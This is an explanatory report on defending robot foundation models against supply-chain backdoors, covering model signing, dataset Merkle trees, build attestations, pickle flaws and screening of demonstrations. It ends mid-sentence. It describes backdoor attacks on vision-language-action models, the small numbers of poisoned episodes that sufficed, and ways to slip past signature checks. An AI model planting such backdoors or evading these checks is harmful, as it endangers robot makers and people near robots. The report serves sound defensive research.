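# Provenance checks, data validation and unlearning audits against backdoors in robot foundation models

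## Robot foundation models, backdoors and the supply chain

A robot foundation model is a large pretrained model that engineers reuse across many robots and tasks, usually after adapting it. A robot maker can download a checkpoint (a saved file of the model's weights), train it a little further on recordings from its own robot, and use the result to control an arm or a humanoid. This costs far less than training a model from scratch, but the robot then relies on weights that other people produced from data the robot maker may never have seen.

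A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model so that it appears only when a particular signal, the trigger, is present. Without the trigger, the robot works as its buyer expects. The trigger can be an object in front of the camera, a word in an instruction or, in *State Backdoor* (2026), the starting position of the robot's arm.

### From pictures to movements

The most relevant robot models here are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images, an instruction and often the robot's joint state into motor actions. Developers start with a vision-language model, which has learned from internet images and text to answer questions about pictures. They then train it on demonstrations, which are recorded episodes of a robot doing a task, often with a person steering. This second stage can require few changes to the network. *OpenVLA* (Kim, Pertsch and colleagues,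 2024) describes a model with seven billion weights, from Stanford, Berkeley and several partners, that represents each movement as seven numbers. Each number's range is divided into 256 bins, and each bin gets a token in the language model's vocabulary, so the network produces movements by the same procedure it used to produce words. It doesn't write out a plan before acting, so a reviewer has no text to check for signs of trouble.

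A world model instead predicts how a scene will change after an action, and developers use its predictions to train a controller or plan its actions. Some of the newest open models predict both a robot's next action and the resulting state of its surroundings. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) presents one with seven billion weights, and the video company Runway followed with a larger one, Praxis-1, released with open weights in November 2026. In other robots, a language model only plans. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) describes systems where the language model breaks a request into steps and separate software translates those steps into hardware commands.

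### One checkpoint on its way to a robot

OpenVLA is a good checkpoint to follow, because its developers published their data, code and weights and wrote down what they did.

The supply chain of a robot foundation model begins with the pretrained models it is built on. OpenVLA uses two image encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2, and the language model Llama 2. The developers of all three released the weights but no details of the training data. Kim and colleagues could therefore publish everything they had added to OpenVLA, but they could not account for the data behind these three models or control any flaws in them.

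Kim and colleagues trained on 970,000 demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment, a community collection of more than 70 robot datasets with over two million episodes. Each contributing laboratory controls its own recordings, and whoever assembles the training mixture chooses which to include. The team kept datasets that showed a single arm manipulating objects in view of an external camera, gave more weight to varied ones, removed empty actions from one dataset, and dropped another for the last third of training because the model was learning it poorly. These filters all concern format, variety and performance, so a contributor could alter some episodes, keep the format right, and get past every one of them. Planting a backdoor by altering or adding training examples is called data poisoning.

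Pretraining on this mixture took 64 data-centre processors two weeks. Whoever runs the pretraining controls the data, the training objective and the final weights, while a customer who outsources it sees mainly the result. People who download a model are often no better off. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) points out that many of the leading VLAs come with code for fine-tuning and running the model, but their pretraining code and data stay private. OpenVLA is unusually open about its pretraining code and data.

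The team then published the checkpoint on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. After that, the publisher's account and the hosting site control what people download. An intruder could replace the file, and a stranger could upload an altered copy under a plausible name. Any defect in a popular checkpoint also spreads widely. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) notes that many later models used OpenVLA as their backbone. Commercial models are now reused in the same way. According to Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026), three companies have adapted a single Praxis-1 checkpoint to a legged humanoid, a six-axis industrial arm and a two-armed warehouse robot.

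Integrating a downloaded model into a robot usually starts with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Kim and colleagues needed 10 to 150 demonstrations to fine-tune a model for a new task, and the training took 5 to 15 hours on eight processors. The robot maker or a contractor controls this step, and either could introduce poisoned demonstrations without knowing it. A set of 150 recordings is small enough for a person to watch in full, unlike one of 970,000, but a single bad episode also makes up a far larger share of it.

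An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour and takes less computation to train than full fine-tuning. Using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the common method, Kim and colleagues trained only 1.4% as many weights as full fine-tuning and got nearly the same success rate, 68.2% against 69.7%. Because an adapter is a separate file, a third party can publish one for somebody else's checkpoint, and a robot maker's checks on that checkpoint will not cover the adapter.

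The next step is compression, because a robot's onboard computer has limited memory. Storing each OpenVLA weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cut the memory the model needed from 16.8 to 7.0 gigabytes and left its success rate unchanged. Milder compression, to 8 bits, lowered the success rate from 71.3% to 58.1%. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to speed, because on their hardware the 8-bit model issued 1.2 commands a second to a controller designed for five. The compressed file is therefore in effect a new model, so tests of the original do not establish how it behaves, and whoever makes it has an opportunity to alter it.

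Finally, engineers connect the model to the motors. The model may run on the robot itself, as Praxis-1 can, or on a remote server that streams actions to the robot, as OpenVLA's code allows. Middleware, the software that carries messages among a robot's parts, sits between the model and the motors. The robot maker chooses the middleware packages but seldom writes them all, and a bad one could change a command after a sound model has issued it.

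### Where the supply-chain view comes from

Treating models as goods with a supply chain goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which studied image classifiers. It considers a user who either pays someone to train a network or downloads one. The user keeps back some test examples and accepts any network that reaches a minimum accuracy on them. An attacker's network must therefore reach that accuracy on examples the attacker has never seen, while giving a different answer from an honestly trained network whenever the trigger is present.

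Both conditions proved easy to meet. Gu and colleagues trained a detector of American street signs to identify stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a certain sticker. The detector averaged 89.3% accuracy on ordinary images, compared with 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor, and misread 90.3% of the stop signs with the sticker. Some of the effect remained after they retrained a related network on Swedish signs.

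Gu and colleagues then looked at how people obtained models in practice, and this part of the paper is still relevant. The most popular source at the time, the Caffe Model Zoo, listed 39 models. An entry could include a hash, a short string computed from the model file that users could check against their download to detect changes. One well-known model's posted hash did not match the download. Its page had 49 stars and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch. Another 22 entries had no hash. Gu and colleagues suspected that the developer had updated the file and forgotten to update the hash. That seems likely, so the case mainly shows that users were not checking hashes. The paper recommended that repositories require digital signatures.

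*SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers on security and privacy, distinguishes between poisoned datasets, tampered checkpoints and malicious components in robots, and the differences are important for defence. An attacker who poisons a dataset touches only the training examples, so the people who train and publish the model may be entirely honest. An attacker who tampers with a checkpoint controls the training process or the released file and writes the backdoor into the weights, so the published dataset may be clean. A malicious component is software around the model, and the weights can be sound. The review's example is a trojanized package for ROS 2, a widely used robot middleware.

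Each of these leaves evidence in a different place. Inspecting the demonstrations will not expose tampering after training. Comparing a download with the publisher's original will not expose a backdoor that the publisher trained in by accident, and testing the model alone will not reveal a bad package. In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) classify a backdoor by where it entered the system, so one that came through the supply chain remains a supply-chain problem even if its trigger later arrives through the camera.

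### Why acceptance tests miss a backdoor

An ordinary acceptance test runs the robot on its tasks and measures the clean success rate, which is how often the robot completes its task when no trigger is present. An attacker who wants anyone to use the model will keep this rate high, so a good score is no evidence that the model is free of backdoors. The test does not measure the attack success rate, which is how well the trigger achieves the attacker's aim. Measuring that requires knowing the trigger or finding something that works like it.

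Most of the figures for VLAs come from *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a set of 130 simulated household tasks built to study how robots accumulate skills, not for security work. Each task has 50 demonstrations by human operators. Three suites of ten tasks vary the layout, the objects and the goal respectively, and a fourth suite of 100 combines all three kinds of variation. Security papers mostly use the three small suites and ten long tasks from the fourth. The simulator records a success when the scene meets a list of conditions, for example that the bowl is on the plate or the drawer is open, regardless of how the arm moved to get there.

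*BadVLA* (2025), which planted a backdoor in OpenVLA variants by interfering with their training, shows how the two measures work. On the long LIBERO tasks, a model without the backdoor completed 96.7% of episodes, whether or not the trigger was in view. The backdoored model completed 95.0% without the trigger and none with it. *BadVLA* calculates the attack success rate by multiplying the share of successes that the trigger eliminated (here 100%) by the ratio of the backdoored model's success rate without the trigger to that of the clean model (95.0/96.7), which gives 98.2%.

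A careful buyer would probably not have noticed the missing 1.7 points, which amount to one extra failure in sixty attempts. When Kim and colleagues tested fine-tuning methods on a physical arm, they ran 33 trials per method and reported a standard error of about seven points. Normal performance can also be much lower than LIBERO scores suggest. On NVIDIA's RoboLab-120 benchmark, Praxis-1 completed 46.2% of 1,200 episodes, and Runway reports that this beats every open-weight VLA. If a robot already fails at half its tasks, a few more failures are unlikely to make anyone suspect sabotage.

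The 98.2% figure counts tasks that the trigger ruined, and it does not show that the arm did anything the attacker had chosen. Other attacks are more ambitious. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, the trigger is meant to redirect the robot into a different task of several steps. The same label can therefore cover both failing at the assigned task and competently performing the wrong one.

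The other caution is that models can fail on LIBERO tasks without a backdoor. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changed the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings, and models that had scored above 90% fell to 0%. Some kept reaching for an object after it had been replaced with something irrelevant. If clean models fail whenever a scene looks unfamiliar, failure in the presence of an odd object is weak evidence of a backdoor unless a clean model succeeds with the same object in view. *BadVLA* ran that comparison, and its clean models still succeeded in at least 93% of LIBERO episodes with the trigger present, so the failures it reports do come from the backdoor. Attack papers without this control deserve less confidence.

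### Laboratory evidence and the question of timing

The published robot backdoors are laboratory demonstrations, and *BadVLA* tested its attack only in simulation. The literature cited here contains no report of a backdoored model in a robot at work. Such models could still exist undetected, because a robot with a backdoor behaves normally until someone triggers it. *The Missing Layer in Robot Safety Assurance* (The Robot Report, 2026), an advertisement by the security firm VicOne, gives a little indirect evidence that no real case is known. VicOne sells protection and has every reason to mention a real case if it knows of one, yet the advertisement cites only research papers on model backdoors. The real product flaw it describes is a set of Bluetooth weaknesses in walking robots, which researchers disclosed in 2025. These are ordinary software vulnerabilities and involve no tampering with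 a model.

Gong and colleagues observe that these attacks typically require full access to the model and control over the training pipeline, which they regard as restrictive. *BadVLA* argues, in effect, that full access is normal when anyone can download the weights. Both points seem right, but they concern different obstacles. Open weights make it easy to produce a backdoored copy, but they help much less with getting that copy, or a poisoned dataset, to a robot maker. This second step is the one that supply chain checks can make harder.

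A provenance check consults a verifiable record of who made a model or dataset, how, and from what. Data validation means searching the demonstrations for poisoned episodes before training. An audit is a repeatable test of the model for signs of a backdoor, run before and after an attempt to repair the model by fine-tuning or unlearning. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses a particular behaviour or the effect of particular data.

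A common view holds that provenance checks, data validation and unlearning audits must all take place before or during integration. One reason is that once engineers have fine-tuned a checkpoint, merged an adapter into it and compressed the result, the file no longer matches anything its publisher issued, so they can only compare the copy they first downloaded with the original. By then, another company may hold the training demonstrations, or nobody may have kept them. However, a single inspection at download would miss any backdoor introduced later by fine-tuning or adapters. The alternative is to rely on run-time defences, which check or correct the robot while it operates. Much of the research takes this approach. Of the 61 records of defences that Liu, Guo and colleagues collected up to August 2026, an especially large share protects the robot's actions or its operation at run time.

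## Signed checkpoints and records of origin

In 2017, Gu and colleagues asked model repositories to require digital signatures. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released a shared format for signing models in June 2025. According to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), the format lets a recipient confirm who published a model and that nobody has tampered with it since. Publishers can apply the format with model-signing, a free program from Sigstore, which also provides signatures for ordinary software.

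### From files to a signature

The program first hashes each file in the checkpoint's folder. A hash function such as SHA-256 reduces a file of any length to a 256-bit number, called its digest. The same file always gives the same digest, while changing even one bit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with a given digest. The program then writes a manifest that lists every file name with its digest, and signs it with the publisher's private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one. The signature goes into a separate file, so the checkpoint does not change.

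One signature covers the whole folder because a robot checkpoint contains other files besides its weights. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a guide from a software security non-profit, warns that a change to any file a model needs to run can introduce malicious behaviour. NVIDIA's *GR00T-N1.6-3B*, the Hugging Face folder of a VLA for humanoid robots, contains a file called statistics.json. VLAs use such files to convert between the network's numbers and a robot's real positions and movements. Someone who edited this file could change how far an arm travels without changing the weights.

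Suppose NVIDIA signs four files from this folder, and someone later alters one weight in the second file. The first digest below is the real one for NVIDIA's *model-00001-of-00002.safetensors*, and the others are invented.

| File | Digest in the signed manifest | Digest of the download |
|---|---|---|
| model-00001-of-00002.safetensors | 9710d31d… | 9710d31d… |
| model-00002-of-00002.safetensors | 52c8e0a4… | e61b97f3… |
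| config.json | 0fa3716b… | 0fa3716b… |
| statistics.json | b84d25c9… | b84d25c9… |

The buyer's program follows the procedure in Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025). It first checks the signature on the manifest, which is valid because the manifest is unchanged. It then hashes the downloaded files, finds that the second digest differs from the one in the manifest, and reports a failure. The attacker could write the new digest into the manifest, but that would make the signature invalid. They could also sign the new manifest with their own key. That signature would be valid, so the buyer has to tell the program whose signature to expect.

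An easier attack is to delete the signature, which works on any buyer who accepts unsigned models. An attacker can also add a file to the model's folder. Sigstore's *Releases* describe an option to ignore files not listed in the manifest, and a buyer who turns it on will not notice the added file.

The check is fast enough that computing time is no reason to skip it. A 14-gigabyte language model took 2.1 seconds to sign and 1.8 seconds to verify, according to an older version of the program's documentation quoted by Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects. OpenVLA's folder is about the same size.

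Keeping a private key safe for years is hard, since a thief who copies it can sign anything without the owner noticing. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends a method without long-lived keys. The publisher logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties this identity to the signature and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from. The publisher distributes the model with a proof that its entry is in the log, so buyers can still verify the model after the certificate expires.

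An intruder who takes over the publisher's account can still sign a bad model. The publisher can detect this from the log, but only if it watches for signatures it did not make. Google (2025), which helped develop the program, says the log also rules out "split-view" attacks, in which one target receives a different model from everyone else.

### Merkle trees for datasets

A flat manifest is awkward for a dataset of a million demonstrations, because a laboratory may want to check one episode without handling the digests of all the others. A Merkle tree allows this. With four episodes, A to D, the dataset's owner hashes each episode, then hashes the digests of A and B together and those of C and D together. The owner then hashes these two results into a single digest, called the root, and signs only the root.

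If someone later rewrites the instruction attached to episode D, the digest of D changes. That changes the combined digest of C and D, which in turn changes the root, so the root no longer matches the signed one. To confirm that D is genuine, a user needs only D, the digest of C, the combined digest of A and B, and the signed root. The number of extra digests grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size. Checking one of OpenVLA's 970,000 demonstrations would require 20.

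Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, built such a tree for about 9,600 traffic recordings used to train a network to recognise vehicles by sound. Each recording's digest covers its identifier, label, audio file and the features computed from the audio. The training program checks the root before loading any data and stops if it is wrong. Ordinary testing would have been a poor substitute for this check. When Dahme corrupted 48 labels, 0.5% of the total, the network mistook 95.7% of trucks for cars, but its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6% because trucks made up less than 3% of the recordings.

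Dahme goes too far in concluding that cryptographic records of this kind are the only reliable defence. Dahme's own list of possible attackers includes a compromised labelling company, which would supply false labels before anyone built the tree, so the signed root would certify them. In robotics, the equivalent is a laboratory that contributes doctored episodes to a shared collection.

Signing data earlier leaves less opportunity to alter it undetected. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from a coalition that sets standards for authenticating media, discusses data whose signature can be traced to the sensor that recorded it. If a robot's camera signed its own video, the signature would reveal later edits, but not whether the scene in front of the camera had been staged.

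### Build attestations and bills of materials

A signature identifies a checkpoint's publisher but doesn't record how they made it. A build attestation is a signed record of the build process. The format from SLSA, a framework for securing software supply chains, has fields for the inputs, settings, system that ran the build, and start and finish times. Its outer layer follows in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, which ties each record to a particular file by name and digest.

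Fine-tuning OpenVLA changes its weights, so the new file no longer matches the published checkpoint. An attestation could list the digests of the new weights, the original checkpoint and the demonstrations. A buyer could then trace the new file to an original that they can check.

The value of a signed training record depends on who fills it in. An engineer cannot easily leave out a dataset if the cloud service that runs the training also writes the attestation, but if the engineer writes it, the buyer has only a signed promise. Sigstore's developers have a separate project that generates SLSA attestations for models built on GitHub Actions or Google Cloud, but it doesn't help a laboratory that trains on its own machines.

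In a GitHub discussion, the developer ralphbean describes an AI bill of materials as an inventory of a model's components, training datasets, foundation models and software dependencies. An inventory for OpenVLA would list the three existing models it builds on and every robot dataset in its training mixture. It would be most useful after an accident or the discovery of a problem. If one of those datasets proved to be poisoned, any company with the inventory could find out in minutes whether its robots were affected. The inventory would also show what is unknown, such as the undisclosed training data of those three models.

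Many organisations would struggle to complete such an inventory. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the British innovation company Plexal and the Oxford research centre GCSCC, reports that 78% of workshop participants said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. The survey had 18 respondents, so the figure is only suggestive. The tools are also unfinished. ralphbean was asking how signatures, attestations and inventories should refer to one another, and OpenSSF has listed generating AI bills of materials as a future plan.

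### Weight files that run code

Python's pickle format, for years the normal way to save a PyTorch model, stores instructions for rebuilding objects in memory, and these can include calls to arbitrary functions. A malicious file can therefore take over a computer while it loads, before anyone has tested the model. Hugging Face created the Safetensors format to prevent this. A Safetensors file contains arrays of numbers and a header that describes them, but no executable code. The format doesn't protect against a backdoor in the weights, because the weights are stored as numbers too.

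LeRobot, Hugging Face's robotics library, had a serious pickle vulnerability. The library lets a robot send its observations to a server, which runs the model and returns actions. NVD's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that versions up to 0.5.1 unpickled these messages without checking who had sent them. Anyone who could reach the server over the network could run code on it.

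The Hacker News (2026) reports that the flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity and that Valentin Lobstein of the security firm VulnCheck, who published the details, confirmed it on version 0.4.3. Another researcher had reported it in December 2025. The LeRobot team replied in January that this part of the code was experimental and needed an almost complete rewrite, and that LeRobot had mainly been a research tool. The flaw was still unfixed in late April, with a fix planned for version 0.6.0. The code also contained comments that silenced an automatic warning about pickle.

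NVIDIA's robot software had a similar problem. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Isaac-GR00T TorchSerializer Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a flaw, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, that let a remote attacker run code with full administrator rights without logging in.

Attackers could exploit either flaw without a malicious checkpoint, so signing checkpoints would not have stopped them. The flaws also limit the protection that a check at download provides, because an intruder who controls the server can replace a model after the robot maker has verified it.

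### What robot checkpoints carry

OpenVLA, GR00T N1.6 and SmolVLA, a small VLA from the LeRobot team, store their weights in Safetensors format. None had a signature file in its Hugging Face folder, according to file lists from October 2025 (OpenVLA), November 2025 (LeRobot's *smolvla_base*) and April 2026 (GR00T N1.6).

Hugging Face shows a SHA-256 digest for large files, which is an improvement on the Caffe Model Zoo's missing and outdated hashes. Users can detect a damaged download with the digest, but if an intruder replaced the file, the site would show a correct digest of the replacement. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* likewise distinguishes checking a signature from the checksums that NVIDIA's deployment software runs automatically.

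OpenVLA's folder also contains three Python files that define the network and prepare its inputs. Loading the model in the standard way runs these files. The developers updated one of them after the first release, so a buyer who wants the same model later has to specify the exact version of the folder, including the code.

Unofficial copies need more care. *nvidia-gr00t*, posted by the Hugging Face user nahidalam, contains a GR00T model with a 10.3-gigabyte pickle file beside the Safetensors weights. Hugging Face's scanner listed the three functions the pickle file refers to and marked the file safe. The file stores the state of the training process, so a robot maker can run the model without opening it.

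The missing GR00T signature is surprising because NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all its own models in the NGC Catalog, its download site, since March 2025. People also get GR00T from Hugging Face, and NVIDIA's fine-tuning instructions for the successor, N1.7, identify the model by its Hugging Face name. Signing a published model is evidently practical, since IBM signs its Granite language models and gives users the exact IBM identity to check for.

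Physical Intelligence's openpi project publishes the weights of the company's VLA, Pi-0.5, for the JAX programming framework, but many robot developers use PyTorch. *pi0.5 base* is a third party's conversion to PyTorch. The uploader names the conversion script and the version of the code, and writes that the conversion modified no weights. The converted files still have different digests from the originals, so a signature on Physical Intelligence's files could not cover them. A buyer must either trust the uploader or repeat the conversion and compare the results. The uploader also added two files of normalization statistics, the same kind of data as GR00T's statistics.json.

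Compression causes the same mismatch. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif proposes a standard under which publishers would sign both the compressed and the full-precision weights.

Developers have done more to record training data than to sign checkpoints. OpenVLA's developers described their whole robot training mixture. SmolVLA's page names one dataset and includes a file of training settings, and the page for GR00T N1.6 also names one dataset. NVIDIA gives much more detail for a surgical model, *GR00T-H-N1.7*, whose full data collection has 124,019 episodes from 119 datasets and more than 50 institutions. For another N1.7 variant, NVIDIA links to the post-training data, a community conversion of an older dataset, which adds one more party to the chain of origin.

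A robot maker can use these records to decide which demonstrations to inspect, but cannot confirm that the records are true. Someone can change a dataset's contents without changing its name. OWASP describes this problem in LAION-400M, an image collection that stores web links instead of pictures, and recommends hashing the entries themselves. None of the three Hugging Face folders includes a separate attestation that ties the digests of its training data to its weights.

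### A poisoned model with a valid signature

Suppose a publisher unknowingly trains a VLA on poisoned demonstrations, then signs the checkpoint. The buyer's verification succeeds because the file is exactly the one the publisher signed, but the robot now has a backdoor. Verification would also succeed if the publisher had planted the backdoor deliberately, and a signed copy of the model in *BadVLA* would also pass.

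Signing protects buyers from swapped files and altered copies, but not from bad training data or a dishonest trainer. C2PA's stated protection likewise covers only modifications made after signing.

Even so, a signature on a poisoned model has some value. It identifies the exact file an auditor tested, so the results apply to every copy with the same digest. If somebody later finds a backdoor, robot makers can check whether they have the affected file, and the publisher cannot easily deny having released it.

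### Proving which data produced the weights

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a "proof of training data", meant to show that a declared dataset produced a given set of weights. The trainer commits in advance to the random seed and hands over the data, the code and a series of intermediate checkpoints. A verifier repeats selected stretches of the training to check whether one checkpoint leads to the next. Because models briefly remember examples they have just seen, the verifier can also test whether a checkpoint fits the data that supposedly came just before it. The method caught every attack known from earlier work on verifying training. The largest language model in the tests had about one billion weights.

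Repeating a training run exactly is difficult because different processors round numbers differently, and the small discrepancies grow. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) had the trainer record certain rounding decisions for the auditor to follow. They reproduced training exactly across three types of NVIDIA processor, for an image classifier with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million.

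With a zero-knowledge proof, a verifier can check training without repeating it or seeing the data. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, produced proofs that take 130 milliseconds to check, however long the training lasted. Generating the proofs takes the trainer much longer. For an image classifier with 10 million weights, about 1/700 as many as OpenVLA, each training step on 16 images needed 15 minutes of proving, so a thousand steps would take more than ten days.

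None of these three tests involved a robot model. For OpenVLA, repeating all of the pretraining would take an auditor about 21,500 processor-hours, as many as the developers used, while repeating one fine-tuning run would take between 40 and 120. A robot maker that pays a contractor for fine-tuning could afford to repeat a run, but it would need a contract that obliges the contractor to hand over the demonstrations, code and settings.

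Even with a perfect proof that the declared data produced the weights, someone would have to check that data for poisoned episodes. The proof would be correct even if the data included them, because they did help produce the weights. But a dishonest trainer could no longer hide poisoned episodes by leaving them out of the declared dataset.

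## Screening robot demonstrations for poisoned data

Data validation can find poisoned episodes before training, but it cannot catch a backdoor that someone writes directly into the weights.

### Shared datasets and their contributors

An episode normally contains video from one or more cameras, a written instruction, and a log of the arm's joint positions and commands. Open X-Embodiment and the community datasets for LeRobot are free to download, so a robot maker can examine all of this data itself. Laboratories contribute to Open X-Embodiment, but anyone with a cheap robot arm can publish a LeRobot dataset.

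Bühler and Schutera (2026) report in *!Imperio, smolVLA* that the LeRobot community collection contains 481 datasets, with 22,900 episodes and 10.6 million video frames. Its contributors record in homes as well as laboratories, under very different conditions, and nobody guarantees their honesty. Bühler and Schutera made their poisoned episodes by altering copies of existing recordings, so an attacker doesn't need a robot.

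LeRobot's common file format makes automatic checks easier, because one program can read every dataset. But a screener also needs documentation of which robot the contributor used, where the cameras were and what the operator was trying to do. Without it, the screener may not be able to tell whether an odd-looking episode is poisoned or results from a different camera mount or a beginner's mistake.

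### Experiments with poisoned demonstrations

*State Backdoor* made robot arms fail when they started from a particular position. For each of five tasks, including opening a drawer and inserting a peg, the attacker altered 10 of 100 real recordings but had no access to the model or its training. Five models trained on this data failed in 89.5% to 98.3% of trials from the trigger position. From the normal position, their success rates were at most 3.7 percentage points below those of clean models.

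These failure rates may overstate the effect of the poison, because clean models might also fail from an unfamiliar starting position. The paper does not report how often they do.

*State Backdoor* also tested three defences, none of which examined the recordings. One pruned the finished model, and another compressed the camera images. The third, Semantic Shield, steers a model's attention toward the meaningful parts of an image during training. It lowered the average attack success rate only from 90.0% to 89.7%, which is unsurprising because the trigger was not in the image.

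*Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious attack, called GoBA. When a certain object is in view, the robot abandons its instruction and carries out a task the attacker chose. Human operators recorded the poisoned demonstrations by steering a simulated arm, and the team added about five of them to the 50 clean ones for each LIBERO task. With the object in view, the VLA Pi-0 completed the attacker's task in 97.0% of trials. OpenVLA completed it in 58.4%, and in most of the remaining trials it touched the object without finishing. On ordinary tasks, neither model lost more than 0.3 points in any of the four suites.

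Three other teams tested physical arms using two to five poisoned episodes. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a controller smaller than a VLA for two commercial arms, a FANUC and an xArm. Bühler and Schutera fine-tuned SmolVLA to place a Lego brick on a black square. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang and colleagues adapted Pi-0.5 to move toy food and tableware.

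| Experiment | Poisoned episodes | Share | Trials with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| *State Backdoor* | 10 of 100 per task | 10% | 90–98% failed |
| Zhou and colleagues, Pi-0 | about 5 per task, with 50 clean | about 10% | 97% completed the attacker's task |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5 | 10% | 8 to 10 out of 10 did what the attacker wanted |
| Huang and colleagues, physical arm | 2 per task, with 200 clean | 1% | 57.5% completed the attacker's task, 90% failed their own |
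| Bühler and Schutera | 3, with 320 clean | 0.9% | all failed |

The two results at about 1% poison are the most worrying for anyone screening data, but both have caveats. Huang and colleagues controlled the training as well as the data, but a contributor to a shared dataset would not control the training. When they reran GoBA in simulation with 1% poison, the robots completed the attacker's task in only 8% to 17% of trials on average, depending on the model, though they still failed their own tasks in 73% to 94% of trials.

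Better triggers might narrow this gap. In one LIBERO suite, Huang and colleagues kept their improved trigger but replaced their special training procedure with ordinary training on the mixed data, and still reached 68.8%. They ran the training themselves, so this doesn't prove that someone who only contributed data could do the same, but it makes GoBA's weak results at 1% less reassuring.

In Bühler and Schutera's experiment, the trigger was a word in the instruction, and it lowered the success rate even without poisoning. The clean model succeeded in about 50% of trials with normal instructions and in 27.8% with the trigger word. One poisoned episode lowered the success rate with the trigger to 6.7%, and three lowered it to zero in 90 trials. With three, the arm also went to the fixed position the attacker had chosen, so the model had learned the attacker's behaviour and wasn't merely confused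 by a strange word.

### How rare poison can be

In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues varied the share of poisoned demonstrations. GoBA completed the attacker's task in 84.9% of trials with 10% poison, 66.5% with 2% and 22.9% with 1%. At 1%, there were only enough poisoned demonstrations for half of the tasks to have one each, and the attack worked only in those tasks. Its success rate in them must have been about 46%, with one poisoned demonstration beside 50 clean ones in each task.

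The share of poisoned episodes within a task can therefore matter more than their share of the whole dataset. Similarly, Dahme's 48 false labels were a tiny part of the traffic recordings but about 26% of the truck recordings used for training. A robot maker should count suspicious episodes task by task, because 20 poisoned episodes in 1,000 could all belong to one task with 100 episodes.

In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (November 2026), Syeda and Elmahallawy reproduced four published attacks on SmolVLA with two LeRobot datasets. They poisoned 20% of the episodes for State Backdoor and BadVLA, but kept the 2% specified in the original papers for TabVLA and SilentDrift. They then checked whether the model's first predicted action matched the attacker's in 100 recorded frames. The results might seem to show that very rare poison fails.

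SilentDrift never produced the attacker's action on either dataset. TabVLA produced it in 38% of frames on one dataset and 73% on the other, but it also did so in 14% and 44% of frames without the trigger, so the model had not learned to limit the action to frames with the trigger. Syeda and Elmahallawy conclude that neither attack reliably implanted a backdoor. State Backdoor, at 20%, scored 86% and 74%.

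This comparison does not show that 2% is too little, because the four attacks use different triggers and aim at different actions, and Syeda and Elmahallawy did not run any of them at both 2% and 20%. A larger share of poison did not guarantee success either. BadVLA scored only 38% on one dataset with 20% poison. One of Syeda and Elmahallawy's own attacks fell from 41% to 15% when the poisoned share rose from 10% to 15%, then scored 80% with 30% poison. Together with GoBA's 66.5% at 2%, these results suggest that success depends heavily on the attack's design and its fit with the model.

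The reproduction is somewhat encouraging for defenders because it suggests that an attack that worked with a small share of poisoned data in the original experiments may fail on another model and dataset. An attacker who poisons a public dataset also usually can't choose who trains on it. But robot makers can't assume that any particular share of poisoned data is safe.

### A fixed number or a fixed share

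Research on language models suggests that the share of training data that is poisoned may hardly matter. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models had trained on far more text, so the poisoned documents made up a much smaller share of it.

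If a fixed number of poisoned demonstrations were enough to backdoor a robot model, large datasets would offer little protection. Bühler and Schutera calculate that 1% of the LeRobot community collection would be about 230 episodes. An attacker who needed only a fixed number might manage with the three that worked in their experiment. For OpenVLA's 970,000 demonstrations, 1% would be 9,700, while the fixed number would still be three.

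Bühler and Schutera call it an open question whether the number of poisoned episodes or their share of the data matters. Their experiment could not answer it because they varied the number of poisoned episodes but always used 320 clean ones, so the number and the share rose together. The GoBA test has the same limitation. Separating the two would require keeping three poisoned episodes while increasing the clean ones from 320 to 3,200 and then 32,000.

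The figure of 250 may not carry over for other reasons too. The main language-model experiments poisoned pretraining, while most of the robot experiments poisoned fine-tuning. The units also differ. An episode in the LeRobot collection averages about 460 frames, and a model can learn from each one, so three poisoned episodes may contain more than a thousand poisoned examples. The language models also only had to produce gibberish, which is probably easier to learn than picking up a different object and putting it somewhere else.

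### Watching the recordings

The simplest screen is a person who watches some of the episodes. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 episodes, 20 of them poisoned, and an inspector watches a random 50. The chance that the 50 include at least one poisoned episode is one minus the chance that all of them are clean:

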